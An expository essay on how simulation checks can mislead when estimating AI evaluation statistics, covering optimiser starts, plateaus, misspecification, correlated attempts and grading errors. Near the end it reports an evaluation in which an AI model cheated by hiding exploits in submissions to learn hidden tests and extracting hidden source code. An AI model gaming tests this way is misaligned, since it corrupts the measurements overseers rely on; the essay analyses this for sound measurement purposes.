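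In Sunami and Hattori's analysis of real data from 839 lung cancer patients, one search stopped very close to where it started. They read a lag of about 2.0 months off the survival curves, started the optimiser there, and got 2.050. They then fitted a fuller model starting from 2.050, and the search stopped at 2.047. When they restarted it, the estimate moved to 1.761 and stayed there in the next round, while the average log-likelihood per patient changed only from −1.841 to −1.840. In a simulation with a true lag of 2.05 and a search started at that value, 2.047 would have counted as a nearly perfect estimate.

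### One step from the truth

Stopping early is not always a fault. The statistician Lucien Le Cam proved that a single step can be enough if the start is good. Take a start s and make one Newton step, which divides the slope of the log-likelihood by its expected curvature:

θ₁ = s + ℓ′(s) / (n I(s)).

If the error of s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, then under smoothness conditions θ₁ has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum-likelihood estimate. It is therefore asymptotically efficient, and further iterations do not improve it to first order. In practice, an analyst can compute a crude estimate that meets this condition, take one step, and stop.

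The truth meets the theorem's condition trivially, since its error is zero. One step from there gives

θ₁ = θ₀ + ℓ′(θ₀) / (n I(θ₀)).

Over all possible datasets, the slope of the log-likelihood at the true value θ₀ has mean zero and variance n I(θ₀). The one-step estimate θ₁ therefore has mean θ₀ and variance 1/(n I(θ₀)), which is the Cramér–Rao bound. It is exactly unbiased and efficient at every sample size, even where the maximum-likelihood estimator is neither. A program that stopped after one step would pass the simulation check, but nobody could use its estimator on real data, because the formula contains θ₀, which is unknown.

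The test of 100 questions shows how far apart the two can be. Let the true accuracy be 98%, and suppose the program estimates the log-odds β = ln(p/(1 − p)), as logistic regression does. The true β is 3.89. In the 13% of datasets where the AI model answers everything correctly, the likelihood rises forever as β grows, so there is no finite estimate. One step from the truth nevertheless returns

3.89 + (1 − 0.98) / (0.98 × 0.02) = 4.91,

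which corresponds to a sensible accuracy of 99.3%. From a practical start at β = 0, an accuracy of 50%, one step returns 2.00, or 88%. Even if the AI model gets 98 questions right, so that a finite maximum exists at exactly the true value, one step from zero returns 1.92, or 87%.

### Flat likelihoods

A likelihood is flat in any direction of the parameter space about which the data contain no information. For example, in the probit model for yes-or-no outcomes, the answer is yes if a score xβ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ is positive. The probability of a yes is therefore Φ(xβ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As Freeman, Keele and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Plateau Problem in the Heteroskedastic Probit Model*, the data can determine only the ratio β/σ, so analysts normally fix σ at 1.

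Suppose the data can determine only the ratio β/σ, and an analyst simulates data with β = 2 and σ = 4 but forgets to fix one of the parameters when fitting. A search that takes small steps straight uphill changes the ratio but keeps β² + σ² constant, at 20 if it starts from the true values. If a dataset favours a ratio of 0.55 instead of 0.50, the search ends at β = 2.16 and σ = 3.92. If the estimated ratio has a spread of 0.05, the estimates of σ average about 4 with a spread of only 0.08. The check appears to recover σ to within 2%, although no amount of data could determine σ. If the search starts at β = 1 and σ = 1 instead, it ends at β = 0.63 and σ = 1.26 on a dataset that favours the correct ratio.

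In other models the likelihood has a clear maximum but also a large flat region far from it. Freeman and colleagues studied a probit model in which the noise differs between observations, with standard deviation exp(zγ), where z are observed characteristics. They simulated one dataset of 1,000 observations, with five parameters, and ran the widely used BFGS optimiser from 1,000 random starts. The log-likelihood at the generating parameters was −459. A successful search must end above that value, but only about 300 runs did, and more than 600 stopped at −683 or lower.

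The failed runs stopped on a plateau, where small changes in the parameters make almost no difference to the log-likelihood. Every z in this dataset was 0 or 1, so large positive values of γ make the noise very large for observations with z = 1. The predicted probabilities are then close to one half whatever β is. Predicting one half for all 1,000 observations gives a log-likelihood of −1,000 × ln 2 = −693, close to where the failed runs stopped.

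A search that accepts only uphill steps cannot get from a log-likelihood of −459 down to −683. If Freeman and colleagues had started at the true parameters, they would never have encountered the plateau, however many datasets they simulated. Distance from the true parameters would also have been a poor measure of failure, because all but 15 of the 1,000 runs ended more than 3 units away, including nearly all of those that reached a high likelihood.

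Other optimisers did better on this dataset. The Nelder–Mead method, which doesn't use slopes, stopped more than 31 units below the value at the true parameters from roughly 300 starts. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts downhill steps, did not exceed that value from only 41. The problem also appeared with data from a real survey of 1,295 people on abortion, where more than 600 of 1,000 BFGS runs stopped at least 81 units below the published fit.

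Recoding each z from 0 and 1 to −½ and +½ removes this plateau, because large values of γ now make the noise small for some observations. The model's predictions stay the same once β is rescaled. With this recoding, only three of 1,000 runs on another simulated dataset ended at a likelihood below that of the true parameters. If the check had started at the true parameters, nobody would have had a reason to look for this fix.

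Limiting the optimiser's search can hide a flat or endlessly rising likelihood, just as starting it at the true parameters can. In *Modeling excess hazard with time-to-cure as a parameter*, Boussari, Bordes and colleagues (2019) estimate how long after diagnosis a cancer stops adding to the risk of death. For 3,239 women with pancreatic cancer, the estimate for the oldest group equalled the upper limit they imposed, whether that was 15, 18 or 40 years. The log-likelihood kept rising with the limit, from −3,741.8 to −3,737.1 to −3,727.8, although the fitted survival curves hardly changed. They reasonably conclude that the time is either infinite or too long to be useful. In a simulation with limits at half and twice the true value, every such estimate would have been within a factor of two of the truth because of the limits.

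### Local maxima

The optimiser can also converge to the wrong peak of the likelihood. For example, a parameter might have a true value of 2.0 and a likelihood with one peak near 2.0 and another near 2.5. The position of each peak varies between datasets with an SD of 0.1, and the standard error is 0.1 at either peak. If the optimiser begins from a practical starting point and ends at the peak near 2.5 in 10% of datasets, the bias is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The variance of the estimates is 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.0325, so their SD is 0.18.

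Suppose the peak near 2.5 is the higher of the two in 4% of datasets. In those datasets the maximum-likelihood estimate is about 2.5, and a perfect optimiser would return it.

| | Start at the truth | Perfect search | Practical start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets that give about 2.5 | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| Bias | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Spread | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Coverage | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Efficiency | 100% | 51% | 31% |

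Starting the search at the true parameters hides both statistical and numerical error, because the search finds the peak nearest the truth even when another peak is higher. The middle column therefore contradicts the argument of principle. If this start isolated statistical error from numerical error, its results would match those of a perfect search, and they do not. The large-sample theorem guarantees only that some sequence of solutions converges to the true value, and a search from the truth selects that sequence using knowledge that no real analyst has.

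Someone whose real dataset was one of the bad ones would get no warning, because the interval around 2.5 is as narrow as the one around 2.0 and the program reports convergence in both cases.

Sometimes the likelihood has two equally high peaks. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) fits models to imperfect diagnoses when nobody knows who is really ill. Suppose 20% of people have a disease, and a test flags 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so that 34% test positive. If the labels were swapped, so that 80% were ill and the test flagged 20% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, 34% would still test positive. This swap leaves the whole likelihood unchanged in models of this kind.

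An optimiser started at the true parameters would usually reach the peak with the correct labels, and the check would report a disease rate near 20%. If the starting points used in practice led to each peak half the time, the average estimate would be 50%. A better optimiser would not help, because the peaks are equally high. Hochstedler Webb and Wells assume that the test is better than chance, meaning that the share of ill people it flags plus the share of healthy people it clears exceeds 1. The sum is 1.7 under the correct labels and 0.3 under the swapped ones, so the assumption rules out the swapped labels, and the program can apply it after any search.

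A likelihood with several peaks can still cause trouble when the optimiser's starting values are chosen using the true parameters. Carrizo Vergara, Kéry and Hefley (2025), in *The evolving categories multinomial distribution*, simulated animals moving around a centre of activity and used counts from small survey squares to estimate how they move. The full likelihood takes too much computation, so one of their methods multiplies the likelihoods of pairs of counts. They started the optimiser at half the true home-range size. For the speed of movement they tried several starts, which work out at about 0.11, 0.35 and 1.1 times the true speed, plus 3.5 times when the number of animals was unknown.

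The root mean square error of the log speed rose from 0.21 to 0.38 when the average number of animals rose from 1,000 to 10,000, even though more animals should make the estimates more accurate. Carrizo Vergara and colleagues suspect that the function they maximise has several peaks, and their plots show the estimates falling along separate lines. One of the starting values was within 12% of the true speed, and an ecologist who had to guess the speed might well be further off.

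Starting the optimiser at a fixed multiple of the true value, such as half, makes early stopping easier to detect than starting at the true value, because a search that stops early gives estimates visibly biased toward the starting point. But the starting point always has the right order of magnitude, whether the true number of animals is 100 or 10,000, so the check can still miss peaks and plateaus farther away.

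### Runs that the analyst throws away

Researchers often drop the runs in which the optimiser failed. Suppose it fails exactly when the estimate would have been among the lowest 5% or the highest 5%. The remaining 90% of estimates show no bias, and their spread is 79% of the true spread. Apparent coverage is 100%, because the dropped runs include every dataset whose interval would have missed the true value. But only 90% of all datasets produced an interval that contains the true value, since the other 10% produced no interval.

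Failures at only one end distort the spread and the coverage as well as biasing the average. If the highest 10% of estimates are missing, the spread falls by 16%, and coverage among the remaining runs rises to 97.2% because all the intervals that were too high are missing. Running more replicates would make these values more precise but would not correct them.

Carrizo Vergara and colleagues are unusually open about the fits they discarded. They simulated 1,045 datasets in each setting so that they could remove erratic fits and still have 1,000. They counted a fit as erratic if the function being optimised was almost flat, or curved the wrong way, in some direction at the reported optimum. Most settings had almost no erratic fits.

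The exception was a method that replaces the likelihood with a normal approximation, applied to populations of unknown size that averaged 100 animals. More than half of the fits were erratic, often with estimates at the edge of the permitted range. Carrizo Vergara and colleagues narrowed the range for the average number of animals to between one fifth and six times the true value, simulated 2,090 datasets, and kept 800 (38%). Among those 800, the typical estimate was 4.6 times the true value, and the range capped estimates at six times.

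They are clearly right to advise against using the method in this setting. But the failure rate of 62% is more informative than the factor of 4.6, which describes only the datasets on which the method worked, within limits that nobody could set without knowing the answer.

Starting at the true parameters usually lowers the failure rate in the simulation, but it doesn't help people who will use the program, because they don't know the true parameters. When a fit fails, they also can't discard their only dataset and draw another, so they will change the start, the limits or the optimiser until something converges. A check can include this by writing the sequence of attempts into the code in advance, applying it to every simulated dataset, and counting a dataset as a failure if no attempt converges.

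### When the start is harmless

The starting point does not affect the estimate if the log-likelihood is strictly concave and has a finite maximum, and the search continues until it converges. A strictly concave function curves downward everywhere, like a dome, so it has at most one peak and no plateau below it. For such models, the analyst can save time by starting at the true parameters.

Ordinary probit and logistic regression meet the first condition as long as no predictor is a linear combination of the others. Freeman and colleagues repeated their experiment with an ordinary probit model, also with five parameters. All 1,000 BFGS runs ended at a higher log-likelihood than the true parameters give, and all ended within 0.233 of those parameters. The log-likelihood of an item response model stops being concave when the analyst also estimates how sharply each question separates strong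 test takers from weak ones.

Concavity is not enough without the other two conditions. The parabola in the early-stopping calculations is strictly concave, but the start still mattered because the search had not converged. For the AI model with 100 right answers out of 100, the log-likelihood is strictly concave in the log-odds but has no finite maximum. Once the estimated accuracy is high, each Newton step adds about 1 to the estimated log-odds, so the value the program reports depends on its stopping rule.

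Convergence is easy to test without knowing the true parameters. Under the parabola formula, the slope at the stopping point multiplied by the standard error gives the remaining distance to the top in standard errors, so a product of 0.3 means the search stopped 0.3 standard errors away. The program in the earlier example would not have stopped a full SD short if its tolerance had been set on this product instead of on the relative change in the log-likelihood.

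### Running both starts

Starting the optimiser at the true parameters is most useful as a comparison. The analyst fits every simulated dataset twice, once from the true parameters and once from the starting values used in practice, and compares the log-likelihoods that the two searches reach.

| Result from the practical start | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lower log-likelihood | The practical search failed |
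| Same log-likelihood, same estimate | Both probably found the maximum |
| Same log-likelihood, different estimate | The data cannot separate the two values |
| Higher log-likelihood | The search from the truth stopped early or climbed a lower peak |

The comparison between the two starts needs a tight tolerance. If a search from the true parameters stops with 30% of the distance to the maximum left, its log-likelihood is on average only 0.045 units per parameter below the maximum, a gap that is easy to mistake for rounding. The analyst should report bias, spread and coverage from the practical start, because that is the one users will run.

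Miller and Carter (2020), in *Inference in generalized bilinear models*, made such a comparison, but of the estimates rather than the likelihoods. Their model describes large tables of counts, such as gene activity across tissue samples, and includes hidden factors that the program must also estimate. The estimates maximise the likelihood with a penalty on large values, so they are not pure maximum-likelihood estimates. The practical start comes from a least-squares fit, with tiny random numbers for the hidden factors.

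They simulated 50 tables of 1,000 rows and 100 columns, each with its own parameters, and fitted each table twice, once from the true parameters and once from the practical start. For each of nine groups of parameters, they divided the squared difference between the two sets of estimates by the squared size of the estimates. The largest value in any table was 4 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.2%. This is good evidence that the practical start works as well as the true parameters for data like these. However, with only 50 tables, the check could have missed a failure rate of up to about 6%, and it cannot detect a peak that neither start can reach.

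Boussari and colleagues used many more datasets but a weaker comparison, between average estimates. They drew 30 random starts and, from each one, fitted 1,000 simulated samples of 2,000 patients. The true time until the cancer stops adding to the risk of death was 5.5 years, and the 30 average estimates of it differed by at most 0.055 years. The averages for the other four parameters differed by between 0.001 and 0.048. Boussari and colleagues conclude that the estimates are almost identical whatever the start.

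That is true of the averages, but not necessarily of individual fits. If each start had its own 1,000 samples, Monte Carlo error alone would typically make the 30 averages for the 5.5-year parameter range over about 0.12 years. The actual range is 0.055 years, less than half of that, so the starts probably shared the same samples. In that case, all 30 averages would have been identical if every search had found the maximum, so the differences must come from searches that ended in different places. A range of 0.055 years could reflect a tiny difference in every fit or a difference of 5.5 years in 1% of them. Comparing the 30 fits within each sample would show which, without new simulations.

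If the comparison shows that the practical start often fails, it may be enough to run the optimiser from several random starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood. On the plateau dataset of Freeman and colleagues, a single random start succeeded about 30% of the time. At that rate, the chance that ten independent starts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and with twenty it is below 0.1%. This procedure can be used on real data, so it can serve as the practical start in the check. It does not help when the wrong peak is the higher one, because then the search has found the maximum and the error comes from the estimator.

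## When the real data do not follow the fitted model

Even a program that always maximizes the likelihood can give misleading estimates on real data. A simulation check draws its datasets from the fitted model, so they all satisfy its assumptions. If the model treats attempts as independent, the simulated attempts are independent, even if the real ones were not. A perfect result therefore shows how the estimator behaves when the assumptions hold, but gives no evidence that they hold for the real test results.

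Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, recommends simulation to anyone who doubts that the sample is large enough for the large-sample theorem to apply, but doubts about the model itself require different theory.

### The inverse crime

In an inverse problem, a researcher works back from measured effects to their cause, for example from scattered sound waves to the shape of the object that scattered them. Researchers often test their methods for doing this on synthetic data, and they call it an "inverse crime" to generate the data with the same model that the method uses to interpret them. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) traces the term to a 1992 textbook on scattering by David Colton and Rainer Kress. Colton and Kress warned that the practice leads to "trivial inversion" and wanted the synthetic data to come from a solver with "no connection" to the one under test.

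When the same model both generates the synthetic data and is fitted to them, its errors can cancel. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) says this practice may artificially decrease a reconstruction algorithm's error. Suppose a quantity p produces a measurement of p + 0.2p², but the method assumes that the measurement is p. At p = 0.5 the measurement is 0.55, so the method returns 0.55, an error of 10%. On synthetic data from the method's own model, the error would be zero.

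Wirgin, who uses algebra of this kind, concludes instead that anyone who wants an accurate answer should avoid a method unconnected to the model that generated the data. That is sensible advice for choosing a method, but it doesn't make the same-model test informative about real data. Nobody can choose the process that produced real measurements, so a test ought to reveal errors like the 10% one.

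Wirgin is more convincing about what the inverse crime can uncover. A wave that bounces off a flat mirror returns with the same phase if the mirror moves by half a wavelength, so a single measurement fits infinitely many positions. Inverting data from the exact model makes this ambiguity obvious and points to the remedy of measuring at a second frequency.

Both kinds of test are useful. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that image the inside of a body from electrical measurements, recommends starting with noise-free data simulated from the same model used for reconstruction, to diagnose the program. For further tests, it recommends an independent model, or at the very least a much finer grid.

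Testing a method on data from a different solver may still miss errors that the solvers share. *AdjointFlow* (2026) reconstructs images from scattered waves. It was trained on data from an eighth-order numerical scheme and tested on data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes. The scattering data differed by up to 10%, but all three schemes approximate the same equations, so the test could not detect an error in those equations.

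A simulation check deliberately uses the same model to generate the data and to fit them, a practice known as the inverse crime. This is reasonable as a first test, since an estimator that fails on data from its own model is unlikely to do better on real data.

### What the estimator converges to

When the model is wrong, maximum likelihood still estimates something. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gives the standard account, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber. Let g be the distribution that produced the data and f_θ the model's distribution at parameter value θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

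KL(g, f_θ) = E[ ln g(x) − ln f_θ(x) ],

where the average runs over data from g. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood per observation approaches E[ln f_θ(x)]. The other term, E[ln g(x)], does not depend on θ. Maximising the likelihood therefore amounts to minimising the divergence, and the estimate converges to θ*, the parameter value of the closest model. Even this can fail: White's later monograph, according to a review by Shalizi, covers misspecified models whose estimates do not converge to the best approximation.

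Consider an AI test with equal numbers of one-step and two-step tasks. The fitted model assumes that the AI model completes any step with the same probability p, so it succeeds at one-step tasks with probability p and at two-step tasks with probability p². In reality, it succeeds at 90% of the one-step tasks and 60% of the two-step tasks. No value of p fits both, because 0.9² is 0.81. The expected log-likelihood for one task of each kind is

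0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p) + 0.6 ln p² + 0.4 ln(1 − p²),

which peaks at p* = 0.82. The closest model predicts success rates of 82% and 67%, and both are wrong by at least seven points.

A simulation check would generate data at about p = 0.82, recover 0.82 with almost no bias, and report coverage near 95%.

The value of p* also depends on the task mix, and is 0.88 with nine one-step tasks for every two-step task. Two laboratories with unlimited data on the same AI model would therefore get different estimates if their tests had different mixes. If the fitted model were correct, the mix would affect only the precision of the estimates. The fitted model behind METR's time horizons is also a simplification. Nguyen and Fithian propose alternative success curves, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that uncertainty about human task lengths widens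 the intervals by 14%.

Misspecification changes the standard error as well. With independent observations, the large-sample result becomes

√n (θ̂ − θ*) → Normal(0, V/J²),

where J = −E[d²ℓ/dθ²] is the average curvature of the log-likelihood for one observation, and V is the variance of its slope dℓ/dθ, both at θ* and under the real distribution g. If the model is correct, V and J both equal the Fisher information, and V/J² reduces to the familiar 1/I(θ). Otherwise they generally differ. With several parameters the formula is J⁻¹VJ⁻¹. Statisticians call it the sandwich formula, because V sits between two copies of J⁻¹. An analyst can estimate J from the curvature at the estimate and V from the squared slopes of the individual observations.

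Sandwich intervals are valid in large samples whatever the real distribution is, but Geyer points out that they are intervals for θ*. In the test with equal numbers of tasks, the usual standard error is less than 4% larger than the sandwich one. Intervals built from either standard error have about the right width for 0.82, but we cannot tell from them whether 0.82 usefully describes an AI model whose success rates are 90% and 60%.

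### Eight attempts at the same task

Correlated attempts cause the opposite problem. The estimate converges to the right value, but its standard error is wrong. Suppose an AI model attempts each of 100 tasks eight times and succeeds in 70% of the 800 attempts. Treating all attempts as independent gives a standard error of √(0.21/800), or 1.6 percentage points. But an AI model that has succeeded at a task once is more likely to succeed at it again, so the attempts are not independent.

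Let m be the number of attempts per task and ρ the correlation between two attempts at the same task. The variance of the number of successes on one task is

m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, the amount by which correlation multiplies the variance. If the analyst ignores it, the 95% interval is too narrow by the square root of the design effect, and its coverage is

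2Φ(1.96 / √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)) − 1.

With m = 8 this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | True standard error (points) | Equivalent independent attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 800 | 95% |
| 0.10 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 471 | 87% |
| 0.30 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 258 | 73% |
| 0.50 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 178 | 64% |
| 0.77 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 125 | 56% |
| 1.00 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 100 | 51% |

The larger correlations are realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation between repeated runs on the same question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across AI models on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval and factual accuracy. They consider a high correlation desirable because it means that an agent behaves consistently, but it also means that repeated attempts add little information to an estimate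 of accuracy.

The independent model would pass a simulation check. Each simulated dataset would contain 800 independent attempts, so the estimates would have a spread of 1.6 points and the measured coverage would be about 95%, but the real coverage at ρ = 0.5 is 64%.

An analyst who looked at the real table of results before simulating anything would see the problem at once. If attempts were independent and each had a 70% chance of success, all eight attempts at a task should have the same result in about 6 tasks out of 100. If the AI model instead always succeeds at 35 of the tasks, always fails at 15, and has a 70% chance on each attempt at the other 50, then ρ = 0.5 and we would expect identical results on about 53 tasks.

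The sandwich formula helps only if the analyst treats each task, rather than each attempt, as one observation. Applied to single attempts, it again gives a standard error of 1.6 points, because it too assumes that the observations are independent. To apply it to tasks, the analyst adds up the slopes for all eight attempts at a task and then squares the sum. With ρ = 0.5, this gives a standard error of about 3.4 points.

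These coverage figures all refer to accuracy on a wider population of tasks, from which the 100 are a random sample. If the analyst instead wants the accuracy on these 100 tasks alone, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. In the example with 50 uncertain tasks, the true standard error is then 1.1 points, and the interval that was too narrow for the population is too wide, with coverage of 99.4%.

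### Choosing an estimator by simulation

One response to misspecification is to make the simulated data more like the real data. The economists Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2019) tested in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* whether such simulations can pick the best estimator for a particular dataset. They used data from an American job-training programme that assigned places at random, so they could take its effect on yearly earnings, $1,794, as the known truth.

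They combined 185 trainees with 7,660 people from a national survey and drew 1,000 samples from this population. They used these samples to measure how well each of seven estimators recovered the effect without a randomised control group. They then ran two kinds of simulation for each sample to see which estimator an analyst would have chosen. A structured simulation fits distributions to the data and draws new records from them, much as a simulation check does. A placebo simulation resamples untreated people and labels some of them as treated, so the true effect is zero.

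For comparison, they included a random choice and a simple bootstrap, which resamples the real records and re-estimates the effect each time. The table shows how much worse the chosen estimator was than the best one, on average. (The dollar figures follow from their percentages and the lowest bias, $16.)

| Method of choosing | Extra absolute bias | Extra mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Structured simulation | about $600 | 16% |
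| Placebo simulation | about $490 | 18% |
| Bootstrap | about $160 | 8% |
| Random choice | about $190 | 142% |

Both simulations were worse than random at finding the estimator with the lowest bias. They did much better on mean square error, because variance made up most of it and the simulations reproduced the variances well.

Results from one dataset are not conclusive, and some of the details changed when Advani and colleagues varied the population. In a version where the recorded characteristics fully accounted for who received training, no method beat random choice on bias. The structured simulation did best on mean squared error, at 90% above the minimum, compared with 276% for the bootstrap.

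Advani and colleagues showed the cause more clearly in a smaller experiment, which compared ordinary regression with an estimator that weights people by their probability of treatment. When treated and untreated people had equally variable outcomes, choosing by the placebo simulation gave the better estimator 97.6% of the time, compared with 100% for the structured simulation. They then made the treated outcomes more variable, a difference that neither simulation reproduced, and the success rates fell to 1.9% and 3.0%. Choosing at random would have succeeded 50% of the time, so simulating from the wrong model systematically favoured the worse estimator.

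Athey, Imbens and colleagues (2019), in *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations*, cite this work and argue for better data-based simulations. They train two neural networks against each other, one to produce artificial records and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The resulting simulator closely imitates a dataset without requiring researchers to specify its distributions. They argue that this leaves researchers less freedom to pick designs that favour their own method. On data from the same training programme, no estimator did best in all three settings, so they recommend choosing an estimator to suit the setting.

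This is a good answer to the complaint that simulation designs are arbitrary, but a weaker one to Advani and colleagues. Their theory requires a simulation to reproduce each estimator's bias and the order of their variances. Simulated records can look realistic without meeting that requirement, and an analyst usually can't check it on real data because the true effect is unknown.

### Simulations that keep real records

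A plasmode simulation keeps part of the real data and generates the rest. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (Schreck, Saadati and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The analyst resamples the covariates (characteristics such as age or blood pressure) from real records, which preserves their distributions and the relationships between them. The analyst then chooses a model for the outcome, sets the effect sizes, and generates new outcomes.

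The simulation check described at the start is already a simple plasmode, because it keeps the real tasks, their lengths and the number of attempts, and simulates only the successes and failures. This protects the check from an unrealistic mix of tasks, but the simulated outcomes still follow the fitted curve. Schreck and colleagues note that plasmode simulation also depends on a representative sample and can't produce situations that the sample doesn't contain.

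Keeping more of the real data can cause new problems. *A Plasmode Benchmark Can Refute but Cannot Certify* (Karim, 2026) used the records of 5,735 hospital patients, some of whom had received a heart catheter. Each simulated dataset resampled patients with the treatment they had actually received. With 50 covariates, nearly every patient had a unique combination of characteristics, which therefore always appeared with the same treatment, but many estimators require that similar people sometimes receive different treatments. In 1,000 replicates, the 95% intervals of two flexible machine-learning estimators had coverage of 29% and 58%. When Karim also simulated the treatments, keeping every patient's probability of treatment between 5% and 95%, coverage for both was 94%.

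Generating the treatments did not remove the advantage of an estimator that shares the simulator's outcome model. Karim compared three estimators by root mean square error:

| Estimator | Its outcome model matches the simulator | The simulator has extra structure |
|---|---|---|
| Regression-based prediction (g-computation) | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Weighting plus regression (AIPW) | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Targeted learning (TMLE) | 0.016 | 0.015 |

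G-computation drops from first place to last when the outcomes no longer follow its model, so the analyst who writes the outcome model partly decides which estimator ranks first.

From results like these, Karim argues that a plasmode can refute a general claim about an estimator but cannot certify one. If someone claims that an interval has 95% coverage under certain conditions, a single simulated world that meets those conditions and gives 60% coverage is a counterexample. A good result in one world carries over to the real population only if the estimator faces similar difficulties there, which the simulation can't show. The argument seems right, and it applies equally to simulations from a fully specified model. But a simulation can refute a claim only if it meets the claim's conditions. The coverage of 29% therefore does not refute a guarantee that assumes similar people can receive different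 treatments, because the simulated data broke that assumption.

Resampling complete records, including their outcomes, avoids simulating outcomes from the fitted model. The analyst still has to decide which units are independent. In the example of 100 tasks with ρ = 0.5, a bootstrap that draws whole tasks with all eight attempts would give a standard error near 3.4 points, while one that draws single attempts would give 1.6. Because the true value is unknown, the bootstrap measures only how estimates vary around the original estimate. In the one-step and two-step example, it would show variation around 0.82 but would not reveal that the model is wrong.

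Biologists can sometimes test an estimator on real rather than simulated data and still know the right answer. Schreck and colleagues describe "spike-in" experiments, in which researchers randomly divide real samples into two groups and add a known amount of genetic material. They can then check whether the estimator detects a difference of known size.

### Errors before the analysis begins

All these methods start from a table of recorded results. Any errors in the table carry over into the values used as the truth in the simulation. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions. An AI model with a true success rate of 80% then scores 72%, the analyst simulates data with a 72% success rate, and the estimator recovers 72%.

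Such errors matter more as AI models improve. The grader's wrong rejections make up 9% of recorded failures when the true success rate is 50%, and 83% when it is 98%.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that grades solutions to software problems by running tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for grading flaws too.

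OpenAI also found that AI models had seen some of the same benchmark's problems during training. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have leaked, and an AI model answers all of those correctly but only 60% of the others. Its score is 68%, and a simulation at 68% can't separate memory from ability. Leaks also distort comparisons, because another AI model may have seen fewer of the questions.

Cheating raises a different problem because the analyst must decide what to record when a model cheats. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public AI model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured time horizon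 depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts.

An evaluation of 100 attempts might produce 60 honest successes, 25 honest failures and 15 successes by cheating. The success rate is 75% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 71% if the analyst drops those attempts. The 15-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is larger than the 8.5-point margin of error on the 75%. A simulation check would pass in all three cases, because each gives a valid table of successes and failures and the check doesn't test how the attempts were scored.

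Correctly graded tasks may still differ from the work that people care about. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update in which METR added more open-ended tasks. When AI models designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. AI models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Even an accurate interval for the time horizon on automatically checkable tasks does not cover this kind of work.

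In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that a benchmark score supports a claim about a broader capability only if performance carries over, and calls this missing step the transferability assumption. That is hard to dispute, but Kalaitzidis also argues that developers gradually adapt both their systems and their idea of the capability to the benchmark, until the field's evaluations can no longer detect the gap between benchmark performance and the broader capability. METR's update counts against this second claim, since METR suspected such a gap, wrote tasks to look for it, and found one.

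## Accuracy scores and head-to-head ratings

Accuracy scores and head-to-head ratings are the two simplest evaluation statistics, and they leave little room for optimisation error. An accuracy score is calculated directly from a formula, and a head-to-head rating comes from a likelihood with a single peak. For both, the main question is whether the reported intervals cover the true value at the stated rate.

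### Exact coverage with 30 questions

Suppose an AI model with a true accuracy of 90% answers 30 independent questions. Only 31 scores are possible, so we can list them all and check which ones give an interval that contains 90%. The usual interval, called the normal interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed score.

| Right answers | Probability | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
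|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.2% | Misses (100% to 100%) | Contains (88.6% to 100%) |
| 29 | 14.1% | Misses (90.2% to 103.1%) | Contains (83.3% to 99.4%) |
| 24 to 28 | 79.0% | Contains | Contains |
| 23 | 1.8% | Contains | Misses |
| 22 or fewer | 0.8% | Misses | Misses |

The normal interval's coverage is 80.9%. When it misses the AI model's true accuracy, it is nearly always too high, because a score that is high by luck also produces a small standard error. A simulation with 1,000 replicates would estimate the same coverage with a Monte Carlo error of 1.2 points, so it would add no information about coverage.

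The Wilson interval avoids the problem by using the standard deviation at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed score. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the score and n the number of questions. At a true accuracy of 90% its coverage is 97.4%. A Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior, meaning that all accuracies are equally likely beforehand, contains 90% for exactly the same scores. So does the Agresti–Coull interval, which is the normal interval after adding the two imaginary right answers and two wrong ones from the earlier example.

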